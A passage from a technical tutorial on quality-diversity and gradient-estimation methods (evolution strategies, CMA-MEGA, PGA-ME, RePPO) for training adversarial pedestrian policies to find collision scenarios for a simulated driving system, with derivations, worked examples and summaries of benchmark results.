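$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(g\cdot\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

Turn the axes so that the first one points along $g$. Along that axis, the estimate has mean $\|g\|$ and variance $2\|g\|^2/m$. Along each of the other $n-1$ axes, it has mean zero and variance $\|g\|^2/m$. Adding these up gives the average squared length of the estimate:

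$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2 = \|g\|^2\left(1+\frac{2}{m}+\frac{n-1}{m}\right) = \|g\|^2\,\frac{m+n+1}{m}$$

The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is the part along $g$ divided by the whole length:

$$\cos \approx \sqrt{\frac{m}{m+n+1}}$$

This agrees with the variance that Maheswaranathan and colleagues derive for a single pair. With $m=1$ it also gives roughly the same $1/\sqrt{n}$ as a random mutation, as it should, because one pair only shows which way along a random line is uphill.

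| | Scenario (12 numbers) | Adversary (20,994 weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine from 100 episodes ($m=50$) | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Episodes for a cosine of 0.5 | about 10 | about 14,000 |

The second row follows from setting the cosine to 0.5, which gives $m=(n+1)/3$. For the adversary, one gradient then takes about 7,000 directions, or 14,000 episodes, compared with 5,000 episodes in the whole first run on the crossing. When the cosine is small, doubling it takes four times as many episodes.

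A gradient estimate with a cosine of only 0.05 to the exact gradient can still train a network. In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) measured the accuracy of such estimates on handwritten digit recognition, where the exact gradient is available, using a network of 3,274,634 weights. With 10,000 samples per estimate, the average correlation with the exact gradient was 3.9%. If those samples were 5,000 mirrored pairs, the formula predicts 0.039. After 2,000 updates the network classified 96.99% of test images correctly, compared with 98.69% for training on exact gradients. Errors in successive estimates point in different directions and partly cancel, while the correct part accumulates.

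That training used 20 million evaluations, each a quick, deterministic pass over 50 images. A tester has to run a simulator episode for each evaluation.

The cosine can also understate how useful the estimate is. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a linear model with every input duplicated. It has twice as many parameters, but the problem is no harder, and the evolution strategy behaves identically once the noise and step size are halved. Much of the error in a network's estimate may likewise fall on weights that barely affect behaviour. Salimans and colleagues saw slightly better results with larger networks.

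In the paper's locomotion experiments, the evolution strategy needed about 7.9 times as many environment steps on a two-legged walking robot to match what TRPO, a policy gradient method, achieved in 5 million. It needed 6.9 times as many on a hopping robot, but only 0.3 times as many on a swimming one. In theory, the evolution strategy compares better as episodes get longer, because the variance of a basic policy gradient grows with the number of steps, while a perturbation estimate uses only each episode's total reward. The episodes in a batch are independent, so they can run in parallel. Training a simulated humanoid to walk took 11 hours on 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 1,440.

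### Finite differences, noise and curvature

The scenario version can use a more direct method, *finite differences*, which changes one parameter at a time, up and then down, and divides the difference in score by the distance between the two settings. With twelve parameters, this takes 24 episodes, and the estimate is exact if the objective is linear and noise-free. On the same objective, an evolution strategy with 24 episodes gives an estimate whose expected cosine similarity to the true gradient is about 0.69. For the adversary's network, finite differences would take 41,988 episodes, and the estimate would not be useful until nearly all of them had finished.

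Noise changes the comparison. If the car's sensors or the road surface vary randomly, the same scenario gets a different score each time. Let $r$ be the standard deviation of that random variation divided by the standard deviation of the change in score that the perturbations cause. Repeating the calculation above with independent noise in every episode gives

$$\cos \approx \sqrt{\frac{m}{m+n+1+n r^2/2}}$$

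With 50 pairs and $r=1$, the scenario's cosine falls from 0.89 to 0.85. With $r=3$, it falls to 0.65 and the adversary's falls from 0.05 to 0.02. Some simulators let the tester fix the random seed, and running both members of a pair with the same seed can remove much of this noise.

Noise affects finite differences more if they use the same $\sigma$ as their step, because each episode then moves only one parameter and the score barely changes. With $r=1$ and four repeats (96 episodes), their cosine is about 0.63. If the step is $\sqrt{12}$ times larger, so that each episode moves as far from $\phi$ as a random perturbation does, the cosine rises to 0.94, which is higher than the evolution strategy's. Finite differences are therefore the better choice for a scenario with a smooth objective, provided the larger step stays within each parameter's realistic range.

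The evolution strategy works better when the objective is curved or has sudden jumps. Changing one parameter at a time may leave the objective unchanged on every axis, even when changing several together would cause a collision. Random perturbations change all the parameters at once, so they can find such a combination.

A tester who already has a rough guess at the gradient can search fewer directions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues stretch the noise along a few guessed directions, such as recent gradients from an imperfect model, and work out when this lowers the error of a single mirrored pair. By their condition, with three guessed directions and 20,994 weights, all the noise should go into the guessed directions once those directions capture about 2% of the gradient's length. So even a poor guess would help, although they did not test the method on adversaries.

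### Several gradients from one batch

Each perturbed episode returns its measures as well as its objective. Replacing the score in the estimate with the $j$-th measure gives that measure's gradient:

$$\nabla m_j(\phi) \approx \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[m_j(\phi+\sigma\varepsilon_i)-m_j(\phi-\sigma\varepsilon_i)\big]\,\varepsilon_i$$

(Here $m_j$ is a measure, and $m$ without a subscript is still the number of pairs.) As Tjanaka and colleagues point out, the number of episodes needed doesn't depend on the number of measures. On the crossing, 100 episodes give three gradients, one each for severity, impact speed and impact angle. The accuracy formula applies to each gradient separately, so all three are poor for the adversary. The angle also needs care, because going from 359 degrees to 1 degree is a change of 2 degrees, but subtraction gives −358.

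The method treats a measure as a black box, so it doesn't matter that impact speed is known only at the end of an episode. Such measures are harder to handle with methods that learn from individual steps.

### ME-ES

Colas, Madhavan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution*, combined this estimate with an archive. Their algorithm, ME-ES, alternates between an *exploit* phase, which raises the objective, and an *explore* phase, which looks for new behaviour. Both phases use the same loop:

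1. Choose an elite and copy its weights to $\phi$. In an exploit phase, the choice is between the two best elites in the archive or, half the time, the best two of the last five updated. In an explore phase, it is one of the five most novel elites.
2. Run 10,000 episodes with perturbed copies of $\phi$, using $\sigma$ = 0.02.
3. Estimate a gradient from them and move $\phi$ one step. In an exploit phase it is the gradient of the objective. In an explore phase it is the gradient of *novelty*, the average distance in measure space to the ten nearest of all the solutions that $\phi$ has passed through so far.
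4. Run the new $\phi$ for 30 episodes and offer it to the archive with its average objective and measures.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, switch phase and return to step 1.

Colas and colleagues wanted every archived score to be based on 30 episodes. Each perturbed copy runs for only one, so the copies never enter the archive, and each batch of 10,030 episodes yields one candidate solution. Their networks had about 100,000 weights. For that size, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.22 between the estimated and true gradients with 5,000 pairs.

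Colas and colleagues tested ME-ES on simulated robots, with no adversary. The first task was to build a repertoire of gaits for a four-legged robot, with an archive of 10,000 cells based on how long each foot touches the ground. Given the same number of episodes, MAP-Elites with random mutation filled orders of magnitude more cells than ME-ES, but its best gait was poor. The best ME-ES gait was about as good as one from TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm with a learned critic. They then disabled one joint or a whole leg and searched each archive for a gait that still worked. Despite its greater coverage, the mutation archive yielded a score of only about 1,000, which a robot gets for standing still. The archives from the alternating version of ME-ES and from a version that only exploited yielded working gaits for every kind of damage. The version that only explored did no better than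 mutation.

The second pair of tasks had deceptive objectives. A humanoid faced a U-shaped wall, and the four-legged robot had to reach a goal inside a maze, where reducing its distance to the goal led it into a dead end. Exploiting alone got stuck in both tasks. Exploring alone solved the maze, which was enclosed by walls, but did poorly with the humanoid, which could wander off indefinitely in open space. Alternating between the two solved both tasks. A competent victim can create the same kind of trap. A pedestrian who walks straight at the car may always make it brake in time, so following the gradient of closest distance leads to a near miss and gets stuck there. To hit the car, he may first have to move away and wait behind the parked van. None of the studies described so far tested ME-ES on such a task.

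### What later work changed

ME-ES makes only one insertion into the archive per 10,030 episodes, which Tjanaka and colleagues blame for its poor performance as a baseline in their 2022 comparison. Colas and colleagues had already suggested partly fixing this by estimating gradients for several objectives from the same batch and offering the archive one solution per objective, at 30 extra episodes each.

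Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies*, introduced MEMES, which runs 32 evolution strategies in parallel, some exploiting and some exploring. Each strategy uses 512 perturbed episodes per step to produce one candidate, where ME-ES uses about 10,000. They chose 512 because larger batches gained little in many of their experiments. Each strategy runs until it stops adding solutions to the archive, then restarts from a random elite, whereas ME-ES runs for a fixed ten rounds. The strategies lasted between 143 and 388 rounds on average, depending on the task and the objective, so ME-ES had been cutting productive runs short.

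On the four-legged robot, MEMES reached a higher QD score and coverage than PGA-ME, which improves policies with a learned critic, although PGA-ME found a better single gait. MEMES was also the only method to get around the trap in a deceptive version of the task. The result on a six-legged robot is more relevant to scenarios. Each solution there is a set of parameters for a fixed movement pattern, with no network, and line mutation did as well as MEMES with the same number of episodes. With few parameters, the gradient may offer no advantage over a large number of mutations.

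Flageat and colleagues also tried offering every perturbed copy to the archive, which helped on a deterministic robot arm task. On the noisy walking tasks, it filled the archive with solutions that had scored well by luck in their single episode. In a deterministic simulator, the practice offsets much of the computation spent on the estimate, because a perturbed copy of an elite is exactly what Gaussian mutation produces. The 100 episodes used to estimate one gradient for the crossing scenario also evaluate 100 mutations, although all come from the same parent.

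MEMES still depends on fast simulators that run thousands of episodes in parallel. Each of its runs on the four-legged robot took 2,000 rounds of 16,384 episodes, or about 33 million episodes. The 5,000 episodes of the first run on the crossing would be enough for nine steps of 512 episodes on the adversary's network, with an expected cosine of 0.11 between the estimated and true gradients at each step.

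## Branching along estimated objective and measure gradients

ME-ES and MEMES follow one gradient at a time, and each batch of perturbed episodes produces one new candidate for the archive. The same batch also yields an estimated gradient for every measure. A search with both objective and measure gradients can steer towards a chosen cell, for instance by raising the impact speed slightly while keeping the impact angle fixed and improving the objective. Fontaine and Nikolaidis used this idea in CMA-MEGA, an algorithm for problems with exact gradients. Tjanaka and colleagues adapted it to simulators, where the search has to estimate the gradients.

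### One round of CMA-MEGA

CMA-MEGA keeps a single *search point* $\phi^*$, the solution from which it creates new ones. Like CMA-ME, it also keeps a Gaussian distribution that it adapts during the search, but this Gaussian produces short lists of *coefficients* instead of whole solutions. Each list has one coefficient for the objective and one for each measure. One round of the adapted version has nine steps:

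1. Run $\phi^*$ for one episode and offer it to the archive.
2. Estimate the gradients of the objective and of every measure at $\phi^*$, using 100 perturbed episodes.
3. Rescale each gradient to length 1. Call the results $g_0$ for the objective and $g_1, \dots, g_k$ for the measures.
4. Draw about 100 lists of coefficients $c$ from the Gaussian and create one branched solution from each:

$$\phi' = \phi^* + \sum_{j=0}^{k} c_j\, g_j$$

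5. Run each branched solution for one episode and offer it to the archive.
6. Rank the branches by how much they improved the archive, with newly filled cells first, as in CMA-ME.
7. Shift the Gaussian towards the coefficients of the top-ranked branches.
8. Move $\phi^*$ by a weighted average of the steps that produced those branches.
9. If nothing entered the archive during the round, reset the Gaussian to its initial state and continue from a randomly chosen elite.

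Step 3 rescales the gradients because the measures have different units. An angle in degrees may change by 60 where the objective changes by 2, so without rescaling the angle would dominate every branch. After rescaling, each coefficient is the distance moved along one gradient. A negative coefficient on a measure's gradient lowers that measure, so the branches can spread in both directions.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis also tried a simpler version that draws its coefficients from a fixed Gaussian and always moves uphill on the objective. With exact gradients, it filled 92% of the archive on their hard-to-cover benchmark, compared with 100% for CMA-MEGA. On the robot arm, it filled 44% compared with 74%, because it reached the edges of the archive but left gaps between the cells it found.

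Adapting the coefficients takes very little computation because, with two measures, the covariance matrix is three by three. CMA-ME would need a matrix with about 440 million entries for the crossing adversary, which has 20,994 weights.

### A worked round on the crossing

Suppose the search point is a scenario where the car misses the pedestrian by 4 metres, so the objective (10 minus the closest distance) is 6.0. At the closest approach, the car's speed is 8.4 metres per second and the angle is 95 degrees. A step of length 1 raises the objective by 2 along its own gradient, the speed by 4 metres per second along the speed's gradient, and the angle by 60 degrees along the angle's gradient. To keep the arithmetic simple, the three gradients are perpendicular and exact, and the round has only four branches.

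| Branch | Coefficients (objective, speed, angle) | Objective | Speed | Angle | Elite already in that cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.3, 0 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 95° | 7.5 | rejected |
| B | 0.4, 0, −0.1 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 89° | none | fills the cell |
| C | −0.3, −0.4, 0.1 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 101° | none | fills the cell |
| D | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 101° | 6.0 | replaces the search point |

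The ranking is B, C, D, A. D has the best objective value of the four but ranks third because B and C opened new cells. C ranks second even though its objective value is worse than the search point's.

Suppose the weights are 0.8 for the first branch, 0.2 for the second and 0 for the others. The weighted average of the coefficients is then

$$0.8\,(0.4,\ 0,\ -0.1) + 0.2\,(-0.3,\ -0.4,\ 0.1) = (0.26,\ -0.08,\ -0.06)$$

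This step takes the search point to an objective of 6.52, a speed of 8.08 and an angle of 91.4 degrees. The point is still in its old cell but close to the corner nearest the two new cells. The mean of the Gaussian moves to the same three coefficients. A branch drawn exactly at that mean in the next round would have an objective of about 7.0, a speed of 7.8 and an angle of 88 degrees, and would land in a cell that none of the four branches reached.

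With estimated gradients, the branches' objective and measure values would differ from those calculated from the gradients. The ranking still works because it uses each branch's simulator results. It can discard a bad mixture of the three directions, but it can't add a direction that all three estimates missed.

### Two ways to estimate the objective's gradient

Tjanaka and colleagues built two variants. The first estimates every gradient from 50 mirrored pairs of perturbations, with rank normalisation. For a network of about 21,000 weights, the formula from the linear case gives each estimate a cosine of 0.05 with the true gradient. That is about seven times the cosine of a typical random mutation, while the best of 100 random mutations reaches about 2.5 times. However, estimation uses half of the round's 200 episodes, and none of the perturbed copies enters the archive.

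The second variant trains a critic with TD3 on the environment steps recorded in all earlier episodes, and takes the objective's gradient from it. The trained critic gives a gradient for any policy without running another episode. Each gradient is averaged over 65,536 recorded steps because the whole round depends on it.

Estimating the measure gradients still takes 100 perturbed episodes, so the second variant also uses 200 episodes per round. The critic improves the direction for the objective but doesn't reduce the number of simulator runs.

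The study keeps perturbation for the measures because of how its benchmark, QDGym, defines them. A critic predicts a total that builds up step by step, where each step's contribution depends only on the current state and action. Each QDGym measure is the share of the episode that one foot spends on the ground, so the contribution of a step of contact also depends on the episode's length. Ten steps of contact make up 50% of a 20-step episode but 1% of a 1,000-step episode. Tjanaka and colleagues add that a measure that does build up step by step in this way could have its own critic.

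Impact speed at the crossing can be written as a sum of per-step signals. In a collision, the signal equals the car's speed at the moment of contact and is zero at every other step. For near misses, the signal would have to equal the change in speed each time the pedestrian comes closer than before, and the critic would need the previous closest distance and speed as inputs. In both cases, few steps in an episode are informative, which makes the critic harder to train.

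### The comparison on four walking tasks

The experiments used QDGym, which has four simulated robots and no adversary: a four-legged Ant, a Half-Cheetah and a Walker with two legs each, and a one-legged Hopper. The networks had between 18,947 and 21,256 weights, about as many as the crossing adversary, and the archives had 1,024 to 1,296 cells. Each method ran with five random seeds per task, with 1 million episodes per run.

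Tjanaka and colleagues compared their variants with three baselines: MAP-Elites with Gaussian mutation, ME-ES with batches of 200 episodes, and PGA-ME, which improves half of its new candidates with a TD3 critic and creates the rest by line mutation. The table gives the mean QD scores in millions.

| | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-MEGA, all gradients by perturbation | 1.65 | 4.49 | 1.02 | 0.37 |
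| CMA-MEGA, critic for the objective | 1.48 | 4.61 | 1.86 | 1.44 |
| PGA-ME | 1.67 | 4.76 | 2.07 | 1.48 |
| ME-ES | 0.54 | 2.30 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| MAP-Elites | 1.42 | 4.18 | 1.84 | 0.45 |

They had stated three hypotheses beforehand:

- *The perturbation variant beats all three baselines.* It did not. It scored significantly lower than PGA-ME on Hopper and Walker, with no significant difference on the other two tasks. It beat ME-ES everywhere except Hopper. It never significantly beat MAP-Elites, and lost to it on Hopper.
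- *The critic variant beats all three baselines.* It beat ME-ES on every task and MAP-Elites on Half-Cheetah and Walker. It did not differ significantly from PGA-ME on any task.
- *The critic variant beats the perturbation variant.* This held on Hopper and Walker only.

Finding no significant difference with five seeds is weak evidence that two methods are equally good. PGA-ME had the highest mean on all four tasks, and Tjanaka and colleagues think more runs would probably make its lead over CMA-MEGA significant on two of them.

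Even with a million episodes, 200 times the budget of the first run on the crossing, perturbation estimates brought no significant gain in QD score over the random mutation used by MAP-Elites. The MAP-Elites scores are somewhat inflated, because each solution ran only once and some scored well by chance. Over ten fresh episodes, the MAP-Elites elites on Hopper scored on average 509 points less than the archive recorded, compared with 187 for the perturbation variant. Subtracting each method's average gap from all its elites would still leave MAP-Elites ahead on Hopper, by roughly 1.3 million to 0.8 million.

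A critic made a large difference on Walker, where the benchmark's threshold for learning to walk is an objective of 2,500. The best policies from PGA-ME and the critic variant averaged 2,619 and 2,302, while no other method's best policy averaged much above 1,000.

The final scores also don't show how quickly the methods improved. On Hopper, PGA-ME reached a QD score of 1.5 million after 100,000 episodes, while the critic variant needed 400,000. Critics also take computing time. Each run took 13 to 23 hours with the critic variant and 3.5 to 7.5 hours with the perturbation variant, so the perturbation variant may be reasonable where the simulator is fast and learning takes up most of the time.

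### Hard to cover or hard to optimise

These results were surprising because CMA-MEGA had done so well with exact gradients. Fontaine and Nikolaidis had compared it with a method modelled on PGA-ME, which combines line mutation with steps along the objective's gradient only. That method filled just 17% of the archive on the hard-to-cover benchmark.

Tjanaka and colleagues attribute the contrast to two kinds of difficulty. Each measure in the benchmark is a sum over many parameters, each of which can add only a limited amount. In a random solution the high and low contributions mostly cancel, so the sum lands near the middle. To reach the edge, nearly all parameters must be at their limits together. Most of the QD score in this benchmark comes from reaching cells rather than improving the solutions in them, and the measure gradients give directions toward those cells.

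In QDGym, a robot can stand still and lift its feet in almost any pattern, so a search can fill the archive with poor solutions. Every method except ME-ES filled at least 96% of the archive, usually within the first 250,000 episodes. The remaining task was to make the robot in each cell walk fast, which takes many good steps along the objective's gradient.

PGA-ME takes far more gradient steps than CMA-MEGA. In each of its 10,000 rounds, it applied ten critic steps to each of 50 candidates, or 5 million in total. CMA-MEGA estimated one objective gradient per round, or about 5,000 in total. Tjanaka and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by having the critic improve each branch for a few steps before the branch runs in the simulator.

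ME-ES performed poorly for a simpler reason. It attempted only 5,000 archive insertions over the run, or at most about five per cell, compared with 500,000 for each CMA-MEGA variant.

This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results. No experiment made the archive harder to cover while keeping the objective the same, and Tjanaka and colleagues call for benchmarks that vary the two difficulties separately.

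They give a different explanation for the gap between their variants on Hopper and Walker. The rewards include extra terms meant to guide reinforcement learning, such as a bonus for staying upright. In earlier experiments by other researchers, an evolution strategy collected that bonus by standing still. A tester who adds helpful rewards for an adversary runs the same risk. If the pedestrian earns a small reward for every time step he spends in the road, a search that uses only the total reward may settle on a pedestrian who stands there while the car waits.

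### Where failure search falls

None of these experiments searched for failures, but the adversarial studies with plain search give some indication of how hard that would be. In the football study, the search could choose a solution's cell in advance, and the hard part was finding a position in that cell that TiZero handled badly. In this respect the task resembled QDGym. The measure space was harder to cover in the traffic study. On the turn across oncoming traffic, CMA-ME filled four times as many cells as random sampling but still left over 40% empty, even with near misses counted.

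At the crossing, where to put the effort depends on what the archive accepts. If it accepts near misses, high speeds are easy to reach, because the car passes at full speed when the pedestrian stays on the pavement. Such a pass fills a fast cell with an objective of zero. Turning these harmless passes into collisions is the hard part, so the problem is hard to optimise, and the 2022 results suggest putting the effort into the objective.

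If the archive accepts only collisions, the same cells become very hard to reach. The car partly controls the impact speed, and a competent driver brakes, so for an impact at 15 metres per second the pedestrian has to prevent the car from braking in time. This looks like the case in which CMA-MEGA excelled, but the measure gradients may not exist there, because an episode without a collision has no impact speed. If only one member of a mirrored pair ends in a collision, the difference can't be computed, and if collisions are rare, most pairs will contain none.

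Branching along estimated gradients therefore looks most promising between these extremes, where every episode has a value for each measure, the values change fairly smoothly, and random solutions still cluster in a few cells. If the 1,000 random scenarios in the first run on the crossing, and the mutations after them, keep landing in the same small region, measure gradients could help. If they spread over most of the reachable cells but score low, the difficulty is in raising the objective.

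With 21,000 weights, reducing the search to three directions makes it much smaller, but 100 episodes give poor estimates of those directions. The estimates are good with twelve scenario parameters, but there is less to gain because CMA-ME can already adapt a twelve-by-twelve matrix. A budget of 5,000 episodes allows only 25 rounds of 200. For a smooth scenario objective, a tester could use finite differences (24 episodes) and about 25 branches per round, which gives around 100 rounds. None of the work described here tests this on scenarios, so a tester should compare it with the plain run before relying on it.

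### Replacing the archive with a population

More recent work suggests that a gradient-based search may not need an archive. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) treats each solution as a light placed at its measure values, with a brightness that depends on the solution's objective and fades with distance. A population's score is the total light over the whole measure space, counting only the strongest contribution at each point. As the reach of the lights shrinks towards zero, this score approaches the ordinary QD score on a very fine grid, up to a constant factor.

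The total is hard to compute directly, so their algorithm, SQUAD, maximises a simpler lower bound:

$$\tilde S = \sum_{n} f_n - \sum_{i<j} \sqrt{f_i f_j}\; e^{-\|b_i-b_j\|^2/\gamma^2}$$

Here $f_n$ is the objective of solution $n$ and must be positive, $b_n$ is its list of measure values, and $\gamma$ sets how far solutions repel each other. Two solutions with objectives 9 and 4 and identical measure values lose $\sqrt{36} = 6$ from their sum of 13. At a distance of $\gamma$ they lose 2.2, and at $2\gamma$ only 0.1. Raising $\gamma$ increases diversity and lowers average quality.

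With exact gradients, SQUAD clearly beat CMA-MEGA on several tasks. The gap was largest in a search for images that vary in seven measures, where SQUAD's QD score was 2,550 and CMA-MEGA's was 270. Grids work worst in such cases because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of measures. CMA-MEGA was slightly ahead on a benchmark with four measures, and the crossing has only two measures. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis leave estimated gradients to future work.

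The method in *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scatters thousands of target behaviours over the measure space and trains a small set of solutions so that each target has a good solution nearby. It matched or beat SQUAD on some benchmarks and did worse on others. All of these experiments used exact gradients.

The step to simulators without derivatives came with Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that each measure is an expected sum of step-by-step signals. Its gradient is then an ordinary policy gradient with that signal as the reward, and the gradient of $\tilde S$ for one policy $k$ is the policy gradient for a combined reward:

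$$\tilde r_k(s,a) = W_k\, r(s,a) + c_k \cdot m(s,a)$$

The vector $c_k$ points away from policies with similar behaviour, and $m(s,a)$ contains the step signals for the measures. The weight $W_k$ on the task reward can turn negative. If an adversary scores 4 and two others with the same behaviour score 9, its $W_k$ is −0.5, so it is rewarded for getting worse at the task. In practice this made training collapse, so the RePPO algorithm fixes the weight at 1. It then trains the whole population with PPO and recomputes the repulsion after every batch of episodes.

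This also offers a way around the foot-contact problem. RePPO trains a critic on contact at each step and locates each policy by its average contact over whole episodes. These two quantities match only approximately, because the critic predicts a discounted sum rather than a share of time, but the method worked well enough to spread the policies out. In a separate experiment on language models, the reward and all the measures arrived only at the last step, as impact speed does, and RePPO still produced clearly different models.

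On four walking tasks, RePPO trained 32 policies for 2.05 billion environment steps in total. It had the highest combined score for quality and diversity on all four, though a later relative of PGA-ME matched it on one. The baselines included PGA-ME and a PPO-based successor of CMA-MEGA. Unlike the QD score, the combined score multiplies the average objective by an effective number of distinct behaviours, after dropping policies that score below 10% of the best one (25% on Ant). It therefore favours a small population of strong policies over a large archive with many mediocre elites.

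An experiment on the video game Seaquest is closer to what a tester wants. All the independently trained policies patrolled near the sea floor. Repulsion pushed some of RePPO's policies towards the surface, and in four of five runs the best of these outscored every independently trained policy. Repulsion might help an adversary find a stronger attack in the same way, although Hedayatian and colleagues did not train adversaries against a fixed victim.

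The 2.05 billion steps far exceed the budgets considered so far. At 200 steps per episode, they would be about 10 million episodes of the crossing, 2,000 times as many as in the first run. Hedayatian and colleagues also regard archives as better suited to exhaustive coverage. Thirty-two adversaries can show a developer a range of weaknesses, but a tester who wants to know at which speeds and angles the search found no collision still needs the grid.

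## Using a learned critic to improve archived policies

PGA-ME had the highest mean score on all four walking tasks in the comparison with CMA-MEGA. It used every episode to test a candidate for the archive, and its gradients came from a critic trained on the records of those episodes. Like any policy gradient, these gradients can improve an adversary's weights but not scenario parameters.

### How TD3 trains the critic

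TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, such as joint torques or a pedestrian's acceleration. It saves every environment step in a *replay buffer* as a *transition* $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$, which holds the state, action, reward and next state.

The critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards weighted less. TD3 trains it without waiting for the end of an episode, because the value of one step should equal its reward plus the value of the step after it. For each stored transition it computes a target:

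$$y = r_t + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\bar w_i}\big(s_{t+1},\ \pi_{\bar\theta_g}(s_{t+1}) + \epsilon\big)$$

- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Nilsson and Cully (2021), who introduced PGA-ME in *Policy Gradient Assisted MAP-Elites*, set it to 0.99.
- $\pi_{\theta_g}$ is the *greedy actor*, a policy that TD3 trains alongside the critics to choose the action with the highest predicted value.
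- $Q_{w_1}$ and $Q_{w_2}$ are two separately trained critics with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The target uses the lower of their two predictions, because an overestimate would otherwise feed into the next target and grow.
- A bar marks a slow copy of a network. At every second training step, each copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the current weights, which keeps the target from jumping about.
- $\epsilon$ is a small random disturbance to the action. It favours actions that still work when slightly changed.

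TD3 then adjusts both critics to reduce the squared difference between their predictions and $y$, averaged over a random batch of transitions.

Suppose the pedestrian cuts his closest distance to the car from 4.0 to 3.7 metres in one step, so the reward is 0.3. For the next state, the slow copies predict 2.1 and 2.6. The target is 0.3 + 0.99 × 2.1 = 2.38. If the first critic predicted 2.0 for this state and action, training raises that prediction a little.

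As long as the victim's policy stays fixed, a transition remains useful whichever adversary produced it, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the driving policy kept learning, old transitions would no longer match its behavior. A victim with memory causes a similar problem. If the driver slows down because it saw the pedestrian two seconds ago, its next move depends on information that the pedestrian's 32 inputs don't contain. Nilsson and Cully limit their method to problems in which the state contains everything that affects what happens next.

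### From critic to gradient

The critic is a neural network, so a program can differentiate it exactly. For a policy with weights $\theta$, TD3 uses the *deterministic policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{B}\sum_{s} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\ \nabla_a Q_{w_1}(s,a)\Big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}$$

$J(\theta)$ is the policy's expected return, and the sum runs over $B$ states drawn from the replay buffer (256 in PGA-ME). The factor $\nabla_a Q_{w_1}$ shows how to change the policy's current action to raise the predicted future reward. The factor $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ gives the effect of each weight on the action. Their product is the change in weights that moves the actions toward higher predicted reward.

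If the pedestrian's network currently accelerates the pedestrian at 0.5 towards the road, and the critic predicts 2.38 for that action and 2.42 for 0.6, the slope is 0.4 per unit of acceleration. Backpropagation converts this slope into a gradient for the network's 20,994 weights, which is then averaged over 256 states. This requires only stored states and the policy and critic networks, with no new episodes. The same critic is used for every policy in the archive.

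A perturbation estimate for a network of this size is very noisy, but running more episodes brings it closer to the gradient of the blurred objective. The critic's gradient is much less noisy but can be systematically wrong, because it is the gradient of a prediction. That prediction may be poor where the buffer holds few transitions, and more training on the same data will not necessarily fix it.

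The target equation also biases the critic in a way that matters for diversity. The critic predicts the reward that would follow if the greedy actor took over after the current action. If an elite behaves quite differently from the greedy actor, this prediction may not match the reward the elite would earn by continuing with its own policy.

### One round of PGA-ME

The search starts with 500 random networks. Each runs for one episode, and the search offers it to the archive and stores its transitions. Every later round produces 100 new candidates:

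1. Train the two critics for 300 steps on random batches from the buffer, and update the greedy actor at every second step.
2. Create 50 candidates by line mutation of randomly chosen elites.
3. Create 49 candidates by copying random elites and moving each copy ten steps along the critic's gradient.
4. Add a copy of the greedy actor as the last candidate.
5. Run each candidate for one episode, offer it to the archive under the usual rule, and store its transitions. When the buffer reaches one million transitions, new ones overwrite the oldest.

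With walking episodes of 1,000 steps, the buffer holds about the last ten rounds. At the crossing, it would hold 5,000 episodes, which is all of the first run.

Nilsson and Cully tested PGA-ME in 2021, without an adversary, on the four simulated robots later used in the comparison with CMA-MEGA, with a million episodes per run and 20 runs per task. They chose the smallest networks with which TD3 still did well, about 20,000 weights, to give plain mutation its best chance. PGA-ME had a significantly higher QD score than every other method on all four tasks. Plain MAP-Elites covered the archive about as well on two robots and slightly less well on the other two, but most of its elites walked badly. ME-ES found good gaits for two of the robots but far fewer distinct ones, even though Nilsson and Cully had cut its batches from 10,000 episodes to 1,000 to allow more insertions.

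TD3 alone, with an archive that only recorded the policies it passed through, was competitive with PGA-ME at finding the single best gait. It did better on the four-legged Ant, worse on Walker and Hopper, and not significantly differently on Half-Cheetah. Nilsson and Cully suggest that TD3's critic has an easier task because it has to be accurate only near the current policy, while PGA-ME's critic has to cover every kind of behaviour in the archive.

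### What the gradient and the mutations each contribute

Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022), in *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, varied the share of PGA-ME's candidates produced by mutation rather than gradients, from none to all in steps of a quarter. Both extremes did clearly worse than the mixtures. Without gradients, the search found weaker gaits everywhere. Without mutation, the QD score also fell, the best gait was worse on two of the four robots, and results varied more between runs. The three mixtures scored about the same, with small differences that depended on the robot, so a tester doesn't need to tune the split carefully.

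They also counted how many candidates from each source entered the archive during the search. Early on, gradient steps and mutations contributed about equally. Later, the gradient candidates added almost nothing, while mutations kept finding improvements until the end. The early phase was short for Hopper and longest for Ant. Flageat and colleagues conclude that the gradient finds the region of weight space where good policies lie, and that mutation then spreads through that region. Line mutation suits this spreading because it steps along the lines between elites.

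By that account, gradient steps matter most at the start, which is the only part of the search that a tester with 5,000 episodes can reach. But the critic has had little training by then. After the 500 random networks, the remaining 4,500 episodes allow 45 rounds of 300 training steps, or 13,500 steps in total, compared with about 3 million in a full run of the walking experiments. A tester could train the critic for longer in each round, at the risk of overfitting it to a small set of transitions. Nobody has measured how much training per round works best for such a short run against a fixed victim.

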